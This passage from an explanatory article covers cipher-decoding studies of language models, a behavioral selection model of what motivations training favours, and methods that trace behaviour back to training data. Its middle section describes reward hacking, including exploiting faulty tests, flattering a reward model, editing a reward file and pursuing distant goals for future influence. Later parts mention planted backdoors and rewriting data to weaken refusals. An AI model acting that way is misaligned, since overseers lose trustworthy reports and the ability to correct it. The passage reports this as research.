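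Input probability mattered less, as predicted. When encoding sentences in rot-13, GPT-4 scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested three more models and found a large effect of input probability in one task, giving the birthdays of public figures. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so it has to have been in the model's training data.

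Some results fit less well. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common of the three in C4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from C4, their substitute for it. With a complete training log, they could have counted the ciphers in the actual training data. Some of GPT-4's errors were also less probable than the correct answers. With a shift of 2, it answered "decryption" when the correct word was "decision", apparently because the instructions had mentioned a cipher.

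Claude 3, one of the models added in the peer-reviewed version, did well on some of the rare shifts. McCoy and colleagues infer that it had a more general decoding method, although it too did especially well on rot-13. Next-word prediction therefore doesn't seem to determine which solution a model learns, since it could learn either a separate letter table for each common shift or a procedure that works for any shift.

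McCoy and colleagues also accept that other training objectives would probably have similar effects. Any system that models the distribution of text should favour probable text, and any statistical learner should do better on tasks it has practised more. The experiments therefore support the predictions but do not show that next-word prediction in particular causes these effects.

### Reasoning models and later tests

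OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a harder test because it was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. But output probability still affected its accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

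On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. Its scores on some of them were nearly perfect, which could have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden sentences were less probable, it was better at decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 than one with a shift of 12.

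The length of o1's hidden reasoning provided further evidence. The model scored 100% on acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on acronyms from second letters, but used far more tokens for the second kind. It also used far more tokens for rare ciphers than for common ones. On the other three types of task, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

These results fit the idea that each kind of training affects a model differently. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems should make a model better at following procedures, and next-word prediction should leave it biased towards probable text. But this idea makes the theory harder to test, because any improvement can be attributed to the newer training and any remaining weakness to the older. An analyst therefore needs to predict in advance how strong each effect will be. McCoy and colleagues predict only that one case will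 be harder than another. If a model gets everything right, its accuracy can't confirm or refute that prediction, though the effort it uses might.

More recently, Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. The table shows how many it decoded correctly when allowed to write out its working.

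| Hidden text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o was much better at decoding English than nonsense, as the account based on output probability predicts. It also did best on the common shift of 3, but only with English words. With nonsense words it did slightly worse on that shift (28% against 40%), a difference of only three texts. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model may have memorised how particular English words look in Caesar's cipher, which is narrower than learning to decode a shift of 3.

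GPT-4o and o1 are old models as of late 2026, so these figures are not reliable estimates of what current systems can do. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem, because a short program decodes every shift equally well. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks.

### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris used a similar method to predict what an AI system might come to pursue. Their behavioral selection model starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever in the system produces rewarded behaviour. They call any computation that affects the system's actions a cognitive pattern. Training selects for a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence, which is how much the system's behaviour depends on that pattern.

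A motivation, in their sense, is a cognitive pattern that favours actions the system expects to lead to some result. The result could be anything from a long-term plan to a closing bracket after every opening one. The term describes behaviour, so it does not imply that the network has a separate component containing a desire.

To predict which motivations training will favour, a researcher draws a diagram of causes and effects. For each candidate motivation, the researcher asks what a system with that motivation would do, and whether those actions would lead to reward and so give the motivation more influence over later behaviour. The more the actions would increase that influence, the fitter the motivation is.

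Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. In an invented version, one of ten tests is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer, and the reward model gives up to five points but scores code with reassuring comments slightly too high.

| What the agent pursues | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Total reward |
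|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does what the user wanted | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Passing tests and nothing else | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Passing tests and pleasing the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward itself | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A distant goal that depends on the agent's future influence | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Training disfavors the first two motivations because they lead to less than the maximum reward. Agents with the other three get the same reward because they act the same way, though for different reasons. An agent that pursues reward writes code that passes the tests because passing them is rewarded. An agent with a distant goal, such as the existence of a great many paperclips, might write the same code because high reward makes it more likely to have influence later. The agent in the third row needs no such reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris call its mixture of motivations a "kludge", and it might consist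 of many habits that each apply to one kind of task.

Another candidate motivation is to pursue a high number in the file where the training program records the agent's rewards. If the agent can raise that number only by writing code that earns a high reward, this motivation is as fit as the last three in the table. If the agent could edit the file directly, it might do so without earning any reward, and the motivation would lose its advantage. So the fitness of a motivation can depend on what the agent can do as well as on the reward rule.

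These motivations would lead to different behaviour if the rewards changed. For example, developers could openly offer the agent a high reward for useless work. An agent that pursues reward would accept, whereas one that aims to pass tests would have no reason to. This test works like moving the coin in CoinRun, and it also requires a trained agent.

### Priors over motivations

When several motivations are equally fit, Mallen and Shlegeris appeal to what they call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from the selection of behaviour that makes some motivations more likely than others. This is close to inductive bias, but it also includes the effects of pretraining. They compare the whole process to Bayesian inference, which for two motivations A and B suggests a rough rule:

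odds of A over B after training = prior odds × relative support from selection

If A and B earn the same reward in every situation, the last factor is 1 and training does not change the odds. Similarly, in the cipher analysis, a language model relies on what is probable in general when the coded message does not determine the answer.

The rule also explains why a motivation that earns less than the maximum reward may survive. The agent that pursues what the user wanted earns 13 points instead of 15, but it could still be the most likely result if its prior is high enough and training does not go on too long. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without exploiting faults in their rewards because they never tried to during training. Analysing the task can therefore rule out a motivation that training would have penalised heavily and often, but it can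 only show that a motivation that loses a little reward is less likely.

They discuss several possible priors, which point in different directions:

- **Pretraining.** Models learn to imitate human text first, and much of that behaviour seems to survive later training.
- **Simplicity.** A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than many special habits, which favours pursuing reward or a distant goal.
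- **Speed.** A habit that applies directly to the task needs less reasoning than working out how the task serves some further goal, which favours kludges.
- **Number.** There are many more possible distant goals than ways of pursuing reward, which might make some distant goal the likeliest outcome.
- **Salience.** Developers may describe the motivation they want in the training material, which could make it easier for the model to acquire.

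Nobody knows how much weight each of these should have. One reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, because a large number of possibilities can still have a tiny total probability. For instance, there are far more ways to decode a cipher wrongly than correctly, but GPT-4 correctly decoded most messages encoded with a shift of 1.

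Another reader argued that speed is not really a prior, because if developers penalise long answers, speed affects reward and belongs with the selection pressures. Mallen agreed about that case, but replied that a network's depth also limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence, whatever the reward. A third reader thought that research on priors would be more useful than further work on the fittest motivations, since the first dangerous systems will probably be far from optimal. Mallen said he would welcome more experiments on priors.

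The order of events may matter as well. If an agent tries a crude way of exploiting faulty tests early in training and the program penalises it, the agent might never try a subtler version that would have earned more. A diagram that shows only which behaviour earns the most reward would leave this out. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model will not be much use if motivations usually depend on such sequences.

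Researchers can measure a prior in simple cases. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave random strings of letters to small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models and asked which of 26 possible shifts had produced them. The strings contained no hidden message, so every shift fitted equally well. Cheng and colleagues used the probabilities that the models gave each answer to show that all three models favoured some shifts over others, in a different pattern for each model.

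A comparable measurement for motivations would require many more resources. Cheng and colleagues examined the preferences of finished models, whereas Mallen and Shlegeris need to know which motivations a training process tends to produce. Researchers would have to train and test many agents on tasks that reward several motivations equally, much as McCoy's earlier study trained and tested 100 copies of BERT.

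## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

Task analysis works forwards, from what a learner had to do to how it probably behaves. Researchers can also start with something a model has done and work back to its training data.

Suppose that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and someone asks where the answer came from. They could mean any of three things:

- Which training documents contain this sentence, or something close to it?
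- Which training examples made the model more likely to answer "Paris"?
- Which property of those examples had that effect?

Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a given behaviour. A document may contain the exact sentence "The capital of France is Paris" but have had almost no effect, because the model was already nearly certain of "Paris" when it processed that document. When an example did have an effect, finding out which of its properties mattered usually takes further work. The effect might come from stating that Paris is the capital, from mentioning Paris and France together, or just from mentioning Paris.

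### Matching text

The simplest approach is to search the training data for the model's words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in the training data that match parts of a response from one of the institute's models word for word. The approach works only for models whose developers have published or kept the data.

A match shows that the text was available to the model, which is useful for checking whether the model copied a passage or saw a test question in advance. It is weaker evidence that the text caused the output, because a common phrase may match thousands of documents and the model might have produced it without any one of them. A search can also miss data that had an effect. In subliminal learning, for example, a search for "owl" would find nothing in the lists of numbers that made a model like owls.

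Looser searches rank documents by the words they share with the output. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. Researchers often use it as a baseline, because a compute-intensive attribution method should at least do better than a word search.

### How influence functions work

The direct way to find out whether a training example affected a model is to remove the example, train the model again and compare the two models. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, takes a separate training run for every example tested. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

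Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula as follows. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss L over n examples. At a minimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel. If the weight of one example z changes by a small amount ε, the minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where the pulls cancel again:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z; θ(ε)) = 0

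Differentiating this equation at ε = 0 shows how fast the minimum moves:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the parameters move by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a query z′, the output that the researcher wants to explain, gives the change in that loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so the influence score leaves it out:

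I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), describes how the example pulls on the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts that pull into movement. The parameters move little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them would raise the loss on the rest of the data, but they can move a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor, ∇L(z′), describes how the movement affects the loss on the query. A positive score means that removing z would raise that loss, so z supported the model's output.

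A model with a single parameter shows how the formula works. It predicts ten numbers whose average is 5, and its loss is half the squared error, so the best value for the parameter is 5 and H is 1. One of the numbers is 14, and the query is 8. The two gradients are 5 − 14 = −9 and 5 − 8 = −3, so the score is 27. Dividing by ten gives 2.7, the predicted rise in the query's loss if the 14 is removed. The actual rise is 3.5, because removing the 14 lowers the average to 4 and raises the query's loss from 4.5 to 8. The estimate is too low because removing a tenth of the data is not a small change. If the 14 were one of a thousand numbers with the same average, the estimate would be almost exact.

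### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks, because developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions.

In the model with two cues that always agree in training, raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The Hessian therefore has no inverse, and the formula cannot be applied. The model's position along this flat direction also determined which cue it followed when the cues disagreed.

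The usual remedy for a Hessian that cannot be inverted is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Damping also shifts the estimate away from the result of leave-one-out retraining. That result is itself an unreliable target because it depends partly on the random seed. Leave-one-out retraining can also hide the effect of a group of documents. If a document appears twice in the data, removing either copy may change little even when removing both would change a lot.

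The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 124.8 million parameters, it has about 16 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of approximating it:

- **GradSim** ignores curvature and measures how similar the gradients of the example and the query are.
- **TrackStar** estimates curvature from how the gradients vary together across the training examples and queries. It reduces the weight of directions that are common to many queries.
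- **K-FAC** treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature by combining two much smaller matrices.

All three used compressed gradients scaled to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

### A test with grammar and facts

Earlier studies of influence functions in pretraining had not clearly isolated the property that a high-scoring example should share with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues isolated one by splitting a corpus into sentences with and without a given property. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. If the first model got a test item right and the second got it wrong, the removed sentences had probably made the difference, so a good attribution method should rank them highly for that item.

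The training data came from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 124.8 million parameters for training sets of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens and 355.8 million parameters for 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models on four grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences in which only one was correct.

| Phenomenon | Correct | Incorrect |
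|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. |
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars. | There are all cars. |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |

For each pair, they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. Because the two versions were nearly identical, this difference should reflect the grammatical property more than the topic. They ranked a sample of five million training sentences by this difference and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The next table gives the results for the largest training set.

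| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top ten with property: GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

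Guessing would score 50% on the pairs, so filtering removed most of what the models had learned about three of the phenomena. Accuracy on "there" with quantifiers stayed high, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. In a manual check, the filter caught 78% of the sentences it should have removed.

K-FAC did best of the influence methods on all four phenomena, but for reflexive pronouns only about three of its ten highest-ranked sentences contained one. BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, because the correct and incorrect versions differ only in a word such as "himself", and the task only requires searching for such words. BM25 matched K-FAC on word order in questions and did worse on the other two phenomena.

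The results were better when scores were averaged over many sentences. In most combinations of phenomenon, method and training set, sentences with the property had a higher average score than the rest. But the top ten sentences for a particular query can still be mostly wrong, and someone investigating a single output will usually look at the top ten.

Unlike most investigators, the researchers also knew which version of each test sentence was correct and had an incorrect version to compare it with. Ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct version alone gave similar results for "there" and for word order in questions, but the comparison was essential for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items.

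Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer in all three phrasings. They analysed only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. That left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for a model they trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one.

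Filtering lowered accuracy on these facts only from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. Removing data even helped with some facts. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw, the model might stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly choose Prague. The full model learned only 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia that the filtered model lost. For those facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names for Common Corpus, and at most 26% for Wikipedia.

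The other high-ranking sentences were often relevant in some way. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Others stated the same kind of fact about a different subject, such as the capital of Germany. For reflexive pronouns, the high-ranking sentences included ones like "the boy hurt his knee", where a pronoun also has to match the boy. But some high scores came from the method. Scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text, and about 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

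Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each with only one random seed. They also chose properties that seemed likely to depend on particular examples, so abilities that models build from many kinds of text may be harder to trace.

### Learning a construction from its relatives

High scores for sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" suggest that a model might learn a construction from related ones. Researchers test this with filtered-corpus experiments, in which they remove every example of a construction, train a model on the rest and check whether it still learns the construction.

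Sindlinger and colleagues describe three such studies from 2024, with conflicting results. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data. These phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their models still learned the pattern, apparently from related constructions. Patil and colleagues removed examples of various grammatical phenomena from 83 million words of Wikipedia and also concluded that models could learn from indirect evidence.

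Oba and colleagues added evidence instead of removing it, by putting made-up words into the training text. The words appeared either in the construction they planned to test, as in "[word] loves herself", or in a related one, as in "[word] helping the child loves herself". The models learned from examples of the tested construction but could not generalise to it from the related one.

The models in the filtering studies may not have generalised. The filter may leave in words that tend to occur near one another, which could raise accuracy modestly above chance. Both results could also be correct, because the experiments differ in how much indirect evidence they provide. A filtered corpus may still contain thousands of related sentences made of familiar words, whereas a made-up word appears only where the researchers put it.

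Sindlinger and colleagues' filtered models do not settle the question, because for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items the researchers deleted sentences containing the words themselves. A model that has hardly ever seen "himself" would struggle to use the word, however much it had learned from other pronouns.

Filtering also shows only whether the direct examples of a construction are necessary for learning it. Even if a model can learn the construction from related sentences, the direct examples may have taught it to the original model. Once they had made the construction easy to predict, the related sentences would have caused much smaller updates, as in the blocking effect.

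### Scores for a trait

An influence score for a single response depends on everything in that response, including its topic and wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions. When asked about getting revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Standard influence scores traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, which had little to do with why the answer was harmful.

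Concept Influence replaces the response with a direction in the network's internal activity. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can often find a direction v among the activations that corresponds to a trait, so that the activations point further along v when the model shows more of that trait. Concept Influence keeps the rest of the influence formula but replaces the gradient of the loss on the query with the gradient of the trait's strength, v · a, where a is the activations. For the answer about revenge, this method picked out training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

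Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by changing the data and retraining. They used four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths problems. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained model less "evil", as rated by another language model, and Concept Influence worked better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an "evil" rating of about 1 out of 100, while training on the selected examples gave ratings roughly ten times as high.

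*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. They can help developers find troublesome data before fine-tuning. For a prompt x with training answer y, the method compares the activations for y with those for y′, the answer that the model would have given anyway:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

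This score is called the projection difference. Suppose one training answer measures 3.0 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt measures 2.8. Training on that training answer should change the model little, since the difference is only 0.2. Another training answer measures 2.0, but the model's own answer to that prompt measures −1.0. This training answer is less extreme than the first, but it is more likely to change the model because the difference is 3.0. A different model would give different answers, so the same dataset could be risky for one model and harmless for another.

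Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a rough approximation to Concept Influence that leaves out the curvature and most of the effect of parameter changes. Scoring 1,000 examples with the projection difference took 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. An even simpler method, which uses only v · a(x, y) and ignores what the model would have written, took 57 seconds.

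The scores that take little compute worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour of interest, as bad medical advice resembles other harmful advice. They were less reliable for maths mistakes, where the simplest score sometimes found none of the harmful examples. A wrong sum does not look evil, so the activations it produces may not indicate that training on it will make a model behave worse in other conversations.

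The simplest scoring method did best on a real collection of conversations with an assistant, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning a model on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

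All these methods require someone to name the trait first. A developer who has a direction for "evil" can search the data for examples that would strengthen that trait, but the search will not reveal a trait the developer never thought to look for.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

If an influence score measures what its formula implies, deleting the examples that support a behaviour should weaken it, and giving them more weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this with four openly available models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored the fine-tuning examples with a version of K-FAC and selected the top and bottom 2.5%.

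Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Sometimes the behaviour changed in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted, and other weights produced no clear pattern. The scores had still identified relevant examples. One of the highest-ranked examples paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal explaining that Alice is fictional.

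Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. This made the models abstain more when the new answers were abstentions and less when they encouraged answering. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting the same number of random examples.

They repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmful requests. After training on the original data, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard safety test. Higher scores here mean safer behaviour. The table shows the model's scores after each change to the training examples.

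| Change | Examples that supposedly supported refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal did less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. Rewriting the selected examples to discourage refusal had by far the largest effect, but its advantage over rewriting random examples was not consistent. On another test, rewriting the selected examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, while rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346. Rewriting answers to encourage refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

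A large effect from rewriting examples shows that the scores can be used to find places in the data where a different answer would have mattered, which may be useful to someone who wants to change a model. It does not show that the original examples had much influence, because rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it. Explaining why the model behaves as it does requires evidence about the original answers.

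Deletion worked much better for Kowal and colleagues than for Luo and colleagues, probably because their data were so different. In each of Kowal and colleagues' datasets, half the examples were misaligned, and these were the main source of the trait. Luo and colleagues changed a small part of a more ordinary dataset, in which many other examples may have taught the model when to abstain or refuse. When a behaviour has many overlapping sources, removing the highest-scoring examples may have little effect.

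### From examples to properties

A researcher with a list of influential examples still has to work out what they have in common. Some methods narrow the search by scoring the parts of an example as well as the whole. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores each token in a training answer, using gradients with respect to a model's activations instead of its parameters. The highest-scoring tokens might be those of a false claim in the middle of a long article.

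The method was tested by planting small sets of bad examples in otherwise harmless fine-tuning data for three models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. Some examples were harmful, some contained false facts, and others created a backdoor, a trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a prompt. For Llama 2, more than 99% of the method's ten highest-ranked examples were planted ones in both the harmful and backdoor tests, compared with 0.1% and 5.3% respectively for the standard influence function. Finding planted examples is much easier than explaining an ordinary behaviour, because they were made to resemble one another and to cause a specific fault. The test also shows only whether the method finds the planted group, not which of its members affected the model most.

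Token scores help when the relevant property is a word or phrase, but many properties are spread over a whole document. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found one such property by tracing induction heads to the training data. Induction heads are small parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears.

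Chen and colleagues restricted the influence formula to the parameters of one induction head and replaced the loss on a query with a measure of how well the head performed its function. In Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, deleting up to 10% of the training samples, chosen for their high scores, delayed the formation of induction heads, while repeating those samples sped it up. Deleting or repeating random samples had no such effect.

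The high-scoring samples included computer code, mathematical formulas, database entries and nonsense such as the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. They had little subject matter in common but were all highly repetitive. To test whether repetition was what mattered, the researchers had a language model describe the patterns and write programs that generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text strengthened the induction heads by about 10% to 16% in all four model sizes. The new text did not copy the original documents, so the result is good evidence that the structure of those documents mattered.

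The patterns Chen and colleagues found using the smallest model worked better in the largest model than those they found using the largest model itself. An influential property may therefore carry over between models of the same family, even when those models don't share a random seed.

The samples mainly affected how soon the heads formed. The heads eventually reached a similar strength whether the researchers had deleted or repeated the high-scoring samples. They also continued to develop when the researchers prevented 95% of the samples in one stretch of training from updating the model. Repetition occurs throughout ordinary text, so no small set of documents was essential.

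### What attribution takes from the model

Of these methods, only word searches work from the text and output alone. Influence functions need gradients from a trained model, and persona vectors need its activations. Filtered-corpus experiments need a second model trained on different data. The strongest evidence came from studies that combined scores with retraining, because retraining can show that a high-scoring example had no effect.

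Searches that take little compute cannot simply replace the methods that use a model. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task, but varied little between models.

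The approach that makes the fullest use of a training log follows an example's effect through the rest of the run. With s for the step at which the model trained on example z, T for the end of training, ηₜ for the step size and Hₜ for the curvature at step t, the predicted rise in the loss on a query z′ if z had been left out of step s is:

ηₛ ∇L(z′; θ_T)ᵀ [∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇L(z; θₛ)

The product runs over the later steps and describes how they shrink, enlarge or redirect the change that z made. The formula therefore accounts for later training, whereas an example's effective weight measures only how strongly it affected the model at the time. If each later step removed 1% of the change, for instance, about 37% of it would remain after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000.

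The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the results of leaving an example out of one step and repeating the rest of the run. A rank correlation of 1 on this test would mean that a method ranked the examples in exactly the right order.

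| Model | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuning | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The ranges cover different learning rates. Accuracy was highest with small steps, and in tests on small image networks it was also higher for examples seen near the end of training. Each step adds a little error to the estimate, so an example's effect becomes harder to estimate the longer training continues.

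A researcher can get the batches and learning rates from the log and the optimiser from the training code. But computing each example's gradient at the step when the model saw it requires the model's weights from that step.
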